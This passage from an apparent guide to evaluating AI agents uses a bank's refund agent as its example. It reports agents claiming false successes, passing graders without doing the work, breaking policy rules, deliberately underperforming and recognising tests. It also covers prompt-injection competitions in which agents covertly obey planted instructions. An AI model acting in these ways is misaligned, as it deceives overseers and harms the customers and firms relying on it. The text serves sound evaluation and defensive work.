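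Newer agents are still inconsistent between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Their five agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Opus 5.5 varied less than its predecessor, Opus 5, on Terminal-Bench but more on another benchmark, so a newer version is not always more consistent.

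### Checking the path as well as the outcome

An agent can also reach the right outcome in an unacceptable way. Huang examined how often this happens in 456 published runs of a simulated telecom help desk, from a benchmark called τ²-bench. The runs cover 114 tasks with four attempts each. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Huang began with the benchmark's own outcome check and added three others:

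| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---:|
| Outcome check | A wrong result or a missing required action | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 rules drawn from the company's policy and procedures | 391 |
| Support check | Actions and claims that the agent's own readings do not support | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Patterns typical of runs that later fail | 407 |

The other checks flagged 176 of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check. Thirty of the 456 runs broke the rule against restoring a phone line whose contract has ended, and 22 of those 30 passed the outcome check.

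The support check finds a different kind of fault. In one run, the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty of data was left. It then charged $2 for an extra gigabyte, though it had no reason to sell more data. It had followed the rules on top-ups, which required it to check usage and the price, and it stayed under the size limit.

Some flags are stronger evidence than others. A flag from the rule checker shows that the record breaks a rule, as Huang's audited list interprets it. It doesn't necessarily show that the agent ignored something it knew, because four of the rules rely on information about the fault that the agent never received. The total also depends on which rules are counted. Huang leaves out a twentieth rule, against mixing text and a tool call in one message, because it concerns only formatting. The agent broke that rule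 in 452 runs.

A flag from the support check shows that the agent had no recorded reason for what it did or claimed, though the agent may still have been right. In most of the flagged runs, the agent said it had fixed the fault without first running a test that showed the system was healthy, and sometimes the fault was gone.

The warning monitor gives the weakest flags. It is a statistical model trained on the outcome check's verdicts to predict which runs would fail that check, and Huang set its threshold to allow false alarms in up to 10% of runs. It raised an alarm in 22 runs that passed the check, and these alarms are false by the standard it was trained on. They include the six runs that raise the total from 401 to 407, so 401 is the better-supported figure. Because the monitor learned from the outcome check, its agreement with that check on 161 failures is not independent confirmation.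 The monitor missed all 30 forbidden restorations.

No check flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this does not prove that the agent complied. Each check covers only the failures it was designed to detect. All four can pass if the agent breaks a requirement that the company has never written down, or relies on true facts that somebody selected to mislead it.

Even a rule with no recorded breach needs a careful reading. The agent never made more than one tool call per message in 456 runs. By the 3/n bound, its true rate of breaking that rule would be below 0.66%. But four attempts at one task are not independent, and if only the 114 tasks count as separate evidence, the bound rises to 2.6%. A bound on this rule also says nothing about whether the agent's decisions were sound. (An execution gate that refused to restore lines with ended contracts would have blocked all 30 restorations, though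 the recorded runs cannot show what the agent would have done next.)

Huang's numbers come from one older model, and the checks were simple stand-ins for more developed methods. The pattern probably extends beyond that model. Sediqin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

### Passes without the work

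An agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the task. A grader that compares a number in a file with the right answer does not distinguish whether the agent calculated, copied or guessed the number. Agents can even break out of the test environment, but milder forms of cheating are easier to miss.

Sediqin and colleagues, who work at the data company Centific, looked for them in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They used 108 tasks and five agents, and applied four checks to the recorded results:

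- Does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
- Can they trace the values in the answer to something the agent read or computed?
- Does the agent's closing report match what happened?
- Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail) over five new runs?

To trace a value, the researchers searched the output of the commands the agent had run and the material it had read. They flagged a correct value if the agent had typed it with no sign of where it came from, unless the task allowed a direct answer. Three votes by a judge model settled the unclear cases. By this test, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes were unearned, compared with 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. The researchers checked every flag for GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld them all.

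Such a flag means that the record contains no traceable computation. It does not establish that the agent meant to cheat, and a model may sometimes work out a value in its reasoning without running any code. The check caught only 2 of 45 cases in which the researchers used a simple trick, planting the right answer in code that the agent then appeared to run. The true rate of unearned passes could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

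The agents' own reports were poor evidence too. Among the 97 tasks that the researchers could regrade, the number with confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 for Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bank should not count a dispute as settled based only on the agent's last message.

All four checks were available for 50 of the tasks. The agents had 84 recorded passes on these tasks, and only 19 (23%) survived every check. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42%) survived. Cheating accounted for a smaller share of the rejections there, probably because the tests run the finished work and leave few answer values to copy. The main reason for rejection was that the agent failed the same task in another run.

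A failure on a repeat run does not show that the earlier pass was fake. When the researchers repeated tasks from Agents' Last Exam, results tended to get worse where the recorded run had passed and better where it had failed, and the changes nearly cancelled out over all tasks. An average score can therefore be about right even if many of the passes behind it would not recur.

The measure of stability varies between sets of runs. In one set of repeated runs on 87 tasks, 25% of Sonnet 4.6's results changed band. In another, on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, 46% did. Five runs per task can show that an agent is inconsistent, but give only a rough idea of how inconsistent.

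### Graders and scaffolds

Faulty graders can make scores too high or too low. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on saved outputs, two to nine recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy on τ-bench rose significantly after they removed the 24 faulty airline tasks. The agents' calibration also improved, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

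The same problem affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software and a set of tests grades the result. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. An agent's score could therefore be too low because tests rejected correct solutions, or too high because the agent remembered problems from training.

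Even with a perfect grader, a single run gives an imprecise score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by up to 6 percentage points depending on which run was counted (cited in Sediqin and colleagues). A vendor that runs a benchmark several times and publishes the best result can gain a few points without improving the agent.

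The scaffold can change the score too. If one scaffold retries a failed payment lookup and another stops, the same model may settle more disputes with the first. Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but the finished product may use a different scaffold. The bank should test its refund agent with the scaffold it will use, and test again if it replaces that scaffold.

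### A trial for the refund agent

General benchmarks are not enough to decide whether the bank should switch its agent on. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, classifies most current benchmarks as research tools not designed for such decisions. It proposes testing a product for each task in a fixed order. The first tests check whether the agent can do the task at all. Later tests check whether it stays within its assigned tasks, protects confidential information, remains under the user's control and copes with unusual circumstances. The last two stages test resistance to attack and then consistent behaviour.

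This order saves effort, since there is no point in testing how well an agent resists attackers if it cannot process a refund. But the bank does not have to test consistency last. Once it has built the simulated payment system, running each dispute five times instead of once takes little more than extra computing time, and an agent that passes each test only some of the time is hard to assess on anything else.

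If the bank stages 200 disputes and runs each five times, it should treat the 1,000 runs as 200 clusters when it calculates error bars, for the reason Miller gives for translated mathematics problems. Some disputes should include failing lookups or reworded complaints. For each run, the bank needs the final state of the accounts and the full trajectory, so it can check whether the agent looked for a merchant refund in both records and obtained approval for amounts above $300. Employees should also read a sample of the runs that no check has flagged, because they could discover an unwritten rule there.

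How well an agent must perform in a trial depends on whether it will act alone or people will approve its decisions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. With such an agent, the bank could let it prepare decisions for employees to approve. Employees would have to find the one wrong decision in ten, and they may become less careful after approving a long run of correct ones.

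## Tests that search for failures

In the bank's task trial, most of the simulated customers only want their money back. Some real ones will try to cheat, and a cheat does not pick a dispute at random. Held-out tests and task trials estimate how often a system fails on ordinary cases. Adversarial testing looks for the cases on which it fails worst. If $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker could produce, the two kinds of test aim at different quantities:

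$$\text{sampling: } P_{x \sim D}(\text{failure on } x) \qquad\qquad \text{search: } \max_{x \in A} \text{harm}(x).$$

A system can do very well on the first and very badly on the second. A refund agent that pays double whenever a receipt contains one particular sentence could handle a million genuine disputes without a mistake, because no genuine receipt contains that sentence.

The result of a search depends on effort, since a tester who gives up after an hour may miss what another finds in a month. It also depends on $A$, which the tester fixes by writing a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change, knows and wants. For the bank, three threat models might look like this:

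| | Can change | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief facing the fraud classifier | Merchant, amount and time of a payment | Which earlier payments went through | A score below the threshold |
| Customer facing the assistant | Everything in the messages | The bank's published terms | A false promise, or another customer's data |
| Merchant facing the refund agent | The text of a receipt | Roughly how the bank settles disputes | A refund that the policy forbids |

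A test under one threat model provides little evidence about another. If the bank tests its refund agent only against dishonest merchants, it learns nothing about attacks by an employee who can edit the refund policy.

### Small changes to an image

Research on image classifiers has the neatest threat model. The attacker starts with a photograph and may change every colour value in it, but only by a small amount $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever change $\delta$ the attacker chooses within that limit:

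$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big].$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take about 17 levels within the limit. That gives roughly $17^{3072}$ versions of one photograph, too many to test. Testers run a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the image as correct if the program finds none. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Setting a lower bound requires a proof, known as certified robustness.

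RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with the same set of attacks. Its developers started it because it was still unclear which defences worked, despite more than 2,000 papers on the subject. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier scores 94.78% on unchanged images and 0.00% under attack. In the late-2020 version of the leaderboard, three published defences scored less than 0.3% under attack. Earlier tests of them had presumably used weaker attacks.

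*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard now labels 93.6% of unchanged images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best accuracy under attack in late 2020 was 65.87%. Despite this progress, the attack still succeeds on almost one in five images, in addition to the 6% that the model gets wrong without an attack. The newest models that Bunzel counted date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have moved on to other problems.

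Robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best undefended model labels 99.5% of the images correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model. The average gap across all 98 defended models for this task is 12 points, but it is about 8 when Bunzel compares models with the same or a similar architecture.

The bank should not expect much from such a score for its fraud classifier, because a thief can also make large changes. A thief is limited by which payments they can make and which of those are worth making, and the bank would have to build its own search around these limits.

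### Why prompts have no such boundary

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system do something its operator forbids. They might try to get the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance or promise to waive a fee.

There are too many possible prompts or altered photographs to try them all, but prompts are harder to test because text has no neighbourhood in which the right answer stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any change within 8/255, so the tester knows that any change in the model's label is an error. With text, deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning, while two messages with no words in common can ask for the same thing. An attacker also doesn't have to stay close to any starting text and can continue the conversation for as long as the software allows.

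Without a boundary, testers cannot define a robust accuracy like the one for images. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. That rate depends on the attackers as much as on the system. For example, a thousand careless attempts might give a rate of 1% on an assistant that a skilled tester could break every time.

A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence if the attacks were not designed for the system being tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to a defence easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. The same had happened with image classifiers.

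Even an accurate rate can mislead if the attacker may try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.5\%$, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank can lower this chance without improving the model by limiting the number of attempts per customer.

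### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

To test an agent against planted instructions, the tester gives it an ordinary task and hides an instruction in something it will read while doing the task, such as an email or a web page. The tester then checks whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

Dziemian and colleagues ran such a test as a public competition, with a $40,000 prize pool and support from AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario specified a harmless task, a place where the attacker could insert text and a harmful action. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

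Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' general ability explained little of the difference. Participants saw the models under random false names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company.

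The rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 2.5% and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had a rate of 16% on the same attacks. The original 13 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is more useful as a historical record than as a guide to what the bank should buy.

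Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. This is partly justified, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have these advantages. But the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and a determined expert could do better. The concealment rule also lowers the rates by excluding harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. The more robust models took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time, often without hiding it. The bank loses money when the refund agent pays a fraudster, even if the agent openly reports the payment.

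The tester should report at least three rates together: how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, how often it still completes them when there is a planted instruction, and how often it obeys that instruction. The last rate is not enough to judge an agent, because an agent that refuses every dispute or never opens a receipt also resists all attacks. Qi and colleagues warn more generally that safeguards can make an agent less useful or more expensive.

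Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of planted instructions that the refund agent obeys from 5% to 0.5%, but also cuts the share of honest disputes it settles from 90% to 80%. If one dispute in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, the safeguard prevents one forbidden action in about 220,000 disputes and leaves about 22,000 more disputes for employees to settle. The safeguard isn't worth using if the forbidden action is a $400 refund, but it probably is if the action is a leak of customer records. The bank also has to allow for attackers' reactions, since they will soon plant more instructions if the agent obeys one in 20.

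### When the search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the system can fail. If testers find no failure, there may still be one that other testers could find, or that the same testers could find with more access or effort. The 3/n bound from held-out testing does not apply to such a search, because the attempts are not independent draws from the attacks the system will face.

The competition shows that a lack of recorded failures can be weak evidence of security. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, so with more time participants would probably have broken Opus 4.5 in some of the other 24 scenarios.

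A search that finds no failures is more informative when the testers report their effort and access. Suppose they report that ten paid testers who could read the prompt and the tool descriptions made 2,000 attempts over three weeks and obtained no forbidden refund. The reader then knows at least what kind of attacker the agent withstood. Without such details, "We red-teamed the agent and found no problems" is nearly worthless. The bank could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent and see whether the testers find it. If they miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that none exist.

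Independent testers help because they bring different ideas and have no product launch at stake if they find a failure. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage AI research and confirmed none. The institute also recorded how often the models refused the work, which matters because a model cannot sabotage a task it refuses to do.

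Findings from independent assessors also need to be read closely. In July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the firm's assessments, reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models it was compared with. By scheming, Apollo means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Because the finding is a comparison, it gives little reassurance if the older models are themselves unsafe.

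### Models that recognise a test

All behavioural tests assume that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. A language model may break this assumption if it responds to signs in the prompt that it is being evaluated.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an early measurement of how often a model's written reasoning mentions tests of whether it behaves as intended. They studied one experimental run, a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that preceded any safety training. When the model was given such tests, its reasoning mentioned them in a growing share of cases, rising from 2% to 20.6%, although the run did not train the model on tests of this kind. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up, restates the result. In more recent runs, OpenAI has seen a similar rise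 in broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

How much this distorts a result depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share $r$ of test cases, misbehaves in a share $a$ of those, and misbehaves in a share $b$ of the rest. The test then measures

$$ra + (1-r)b,$$

while the rate in use is $b$ if the model takes real use for what it is. With $b = 10\%$, $a = 0$ and $r = 20\%$, the test gives 8%, which is not far off. With $r = 95\%$ it gives 0.5%, and running more test cases would only make the wrong answer more precise.

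The evidence on $a$ is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, an Apollo talk from November 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In OpenAI's run, misbehaviour stayed about as common as before, or increased, in many of the tests where the model often reasoned about grading. Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. Apollo found signs that a version of Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed.

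The share $r$ is harder still to measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues report results from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared. The first row is also an imperfect measure, because the question itself may give the model the idea.

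Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the outputs of six open-weight models with the models' internal activity. They ran each model three times on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and used another model to check the outputs for signs that the model had recognized the test. Depending on the model, 94% to almost 100% of outputs contained none. Yet a simple statistical measure of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary user messages better than chance. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so this does not prove that the models recognized the test. The measure also hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test.

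Methods that read a model's internal activity cannot yet dependably detect whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special mark in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the mark. The mark is also an imperfect sign of recognition, because it appeared in answers to nearly all MMLU questions but to at most 5% of the harmful requests in one safety benchmark, unless the prompt announced an evaluation. It may therefore track exam-style questions better than suspicion of a safety test.

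In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator judged its results unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition it had observed.

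Training a model not to mention tests would be a poor remedy, since the model could still recognise them. In one test of o3, reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% of cases at the end of capability training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model improved or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

Making the test resemble real use is more promising. A model cannot distinguish two identical inputs, so the bank should build its tests from real disputes and receipts, with names and account numbers replaced. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, whether a model recognises a test depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the setting is. A planted instruction to refund a hotel bill twice is therefore a better test than one to empty the bank's reserves. The bank can also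 compare the agent's decisions in the test with its decisions on similar live disputes, with an employee checking each live decision before payment. An execution gate at $300 is less exposed to the problem, because it blocks the payment whether or not the agent recognises a test.

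## Whether a score from one kind of system predicts another

Testing the refund agent is expensive, so the bank would like to rely on existing evidence about other systems. The vendor of the agent's language model may report that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests in chat, or that it does well on a mathematics benchmark. The bank needs to know whether either result helps predict how often the agent will make a forbidden payment.

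A score is an estimate of an expected loss. Let $s$ be the system, $D$ the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ the scoring rule and $c$ the conditions, such as the tools, the permissions and the number of attempts. The score then estimates

$$R(s, D, \ell, c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(s_c(x), x)\big],$$

where $s_c(x)$ is what the system does with input $x$ under those conditions. If $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the error rate. Changing $s$, $D$, $\ell$ or $c$ changes the quantity. More test cases bring the estimate closer to the old quantity, but not to the new one.

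This argument is valid, but it shows only that one score does not logically imply another. One score could still help predict another, just as height is a useful predictor of weight without determining it. Whether it does has to be tested with data, and the answer may differ between predicting the size of an error rate and predicting how several models rank.

### What 99% means at the bank

Suppose each of the bank's three systems is right 99% of the time. With invented costs, the same percentage might mean:

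| | Fraud classifier | Assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit | One payment | One answer | One completed refund |
| Errors per 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of an error | $9 | $20 | $200 |
| Cost per 1,000 | $90 | $200 | $2,000 |

Most of the classifier's errors are blocked legitimate payments, which cost the bank little. One payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so at most one of the ten errors can be a missed fraud. The agent's errors are mistaken refunds that the bank may never recover.

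The unit also determines which errors count. A score based only on completed refunds leaves out every dispute the agent refused, so an agent that wrongly turned away half its customers could still score 99%. If the vendor's 99% refers to single steps, the agent may get only about 60% of 50-step disputes right, as calculated earlier.

### One piece of code, two graders

The effect of changing only the scoring rule is clearest when two graders mark the same work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with human review on code that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 of these contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*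 (2026) reports that the maintainers would reject roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, it may produce acceptable code on only about 30%. The true figure could be higher, because the tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote such tests to check one particular change. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their code after feedback, unlike human contributors.

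LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a rejection rate of half to two-thirds for code that passed the tests, depending on the model, so halving every model's score may not rank them correctly. If two models had equal test scores, one with half its passing code rejected would produce 1.5 times as much acceptable code as one with two-thirds rejected. Some of the difference may be chance, since the 296 contributions include few from each model.

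### Refusals in chat and forbidden tool calls

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received every request once as a chat message and once in a version with tools, such as a function that starts a wire transfer. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it lacked a required approval or asked for protected records. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

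It is still possible that a refusal in chat makes an unsafe call less likely. To check, let $r$ be the share of requests the model refuses in chat, $u_R$ the unsafe-call rate on those requests and $u_N$ the rate on the rest. The overall rate is

$$u = r\,u_R + (1-r)\,u_N.$$

Gupta and colleagues report $r$, $u$ and $u_R$, so $u_N$ follows:

| Model | Refused in chat ($r$) | Unsafe calls, all requests ($u$) | Unsafe calls, refused in chat ($u_R$) | Unsafe calls, not refused in chat ($u_N$) |
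|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Every model makes unsafe calls at a lower rate on requests it refused in chat than on those it did not, so a chat refusal helps somewhat to predict unsafe calls. For Llama, the rate is about half as high on the refused requests. For Qwen and Command R, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Qwen and Llama refuse almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen makes nearly twice as many unsafe calls.

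The formula also shows that a model's chat score could improve with little reduction in its unsafe-call rate. If Qwen refused every request in chat and $u_R$ stayed the same, Qwen's rate would fall only from 54% to 52%.

However, training can change $u_R$. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that fine-tuned three models on written refusals. Their rate of using a tool on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. Training on text can therefore improve how models use tools, although each result comes from a single training run. The paper also warns that a written refusal does not guarantee that the model withheld the tool call.

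Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording of the requests along with the access to tools. The versions with tools name particular tools, which may itself make the model more likely to use them. The researchers also examined only the calls a model proposed, without carrying them out.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) examined text and tool calls within the same run. The study covered 17,420 runs of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in six regulated fields. When the system prompt included an instruction to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs, or about 5% of those with forbidden requests, still combined a forbidden call with a final message refusing the request. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of its runs that ended in a refusal, compared with 7% for Sonnet 4.5.

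Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The researchers scored the last message, after all the tool calls, so the cases would include a model that opened a confidential record and then declined to share it. That model broke the access rule but did not leak the data to the user. The order matters more for payments, because refusing after the money is sent does not reverse the payment.

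A model can also look safe because it rarely uses its tools. Under a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Sonnet 4.5 used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of them. They conclude that Sonnet's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools.

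I think this somewhat underrates Sonnet, since using no tools is often the right response to a forbidden request. As in tests with planted instructions, the bank also needs the results on legitimate requests. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Command R called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low rate of unsafe calls is therefore partly due to its making few calls of any kind, which would leave many customers without a refund.

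### Safety scores that disagree

Benchmarks presented as measures of agent safety can use very different scoring rules. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares three such benchmarks on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent runs are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows planted instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks.

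The three benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it resisted only 32% of the planted instructions on InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless runs on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. A bank that chose its model by AgentHarm alone might pick one that readily follows instructions planted in a merchant's receipt.

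Comparisons like this need many models. Wang and colleagues use rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between scores on AgentHarm and the recognition of harmless runs on R-Judge was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models.

An earlier worry was that safety benchmarks might mostly measure general ability. Wang and colleagues cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which showed that apparent progress on safety can be entangled with progress in capability. A developer could then report a safer model after simply training a more capable one. The newer results are mixed. Wang and colleagues combined each model's scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the result with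 three other tests:

| Test | Rank correlation with knowledge score |
|---|---:|
| Success at customer service tasks (τ²-bench) | +0.60 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | +0.08 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 |

The knowledge score predicted how well a model does the agent's job, but not how safely it behaves. The correlation with blackmail weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, so it is poor evidence that more capable models are more inclined to blackmail.

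One safety result carried over between settings. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test of harmful prompts. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for knowledge, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which probably explains much of the agreement. The correlation is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' findings, because a test can rank models correctly without showing how often any of them will make an unsafe call.

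### Where capability scores carry over

The best evidence that scores do transfer comes from tests of general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which tested 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Another early study, by Burnell and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, which would make little sense if the benchmarks were unrelated.

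A correlation of 0.73 is strong but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because one test accounts for only $0.73^2 \approx 53\%$ of the variance in the other. If the bank used the first score to predict the second, its typical error would be $\sqrt{1-0.53} \approx 0.68$ times the error from guessing the average for every model.

The prediction gets worse when the bank compares only a few leading models. Suppose the scores on its shortlist are spread $k$ times as widely as those in the full study. If the relation between the tests is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation on the shortlist is

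$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.73$ and $k = 1/3$, the correlation falls to about 0.34. This is one reason benchmark scores are more useful for drawing up the bank's shortlist than for choosing from it.

Some pairs of abilities are also much less closely related than the average suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all correlations among six major benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between HumanEval, which tests code writing, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, was just 0.04. The study required only five models per pair of benchmarks, so individual values like this one are uncertain.

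### From single questions to agents

Studies disagree about whether ordinary benchmarks predict agents' performance. *APTBench* (2025) compared five tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics with agent benchmarks that include SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Most correlations were weak and negative. But *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted agents' scores quite accurately from 100 questions that a model can answer without acting as an agent.

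One study used results for 14 models on four agent benchmarks and 19 ordinary ones. For each agent benchmark, it selected questions from the ordinary benchmarks whose results tracked the agent scores of 13 models, fitted a regression to those scores, and predicted the fourteenth model's score. It repeated this with each model left out in turn. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the average rank correlation was 0.81. Given two models, the method picked the better one 84% of the time. Running a random sample of the agent tasks cost about a hundred times as much for equally good predictions.

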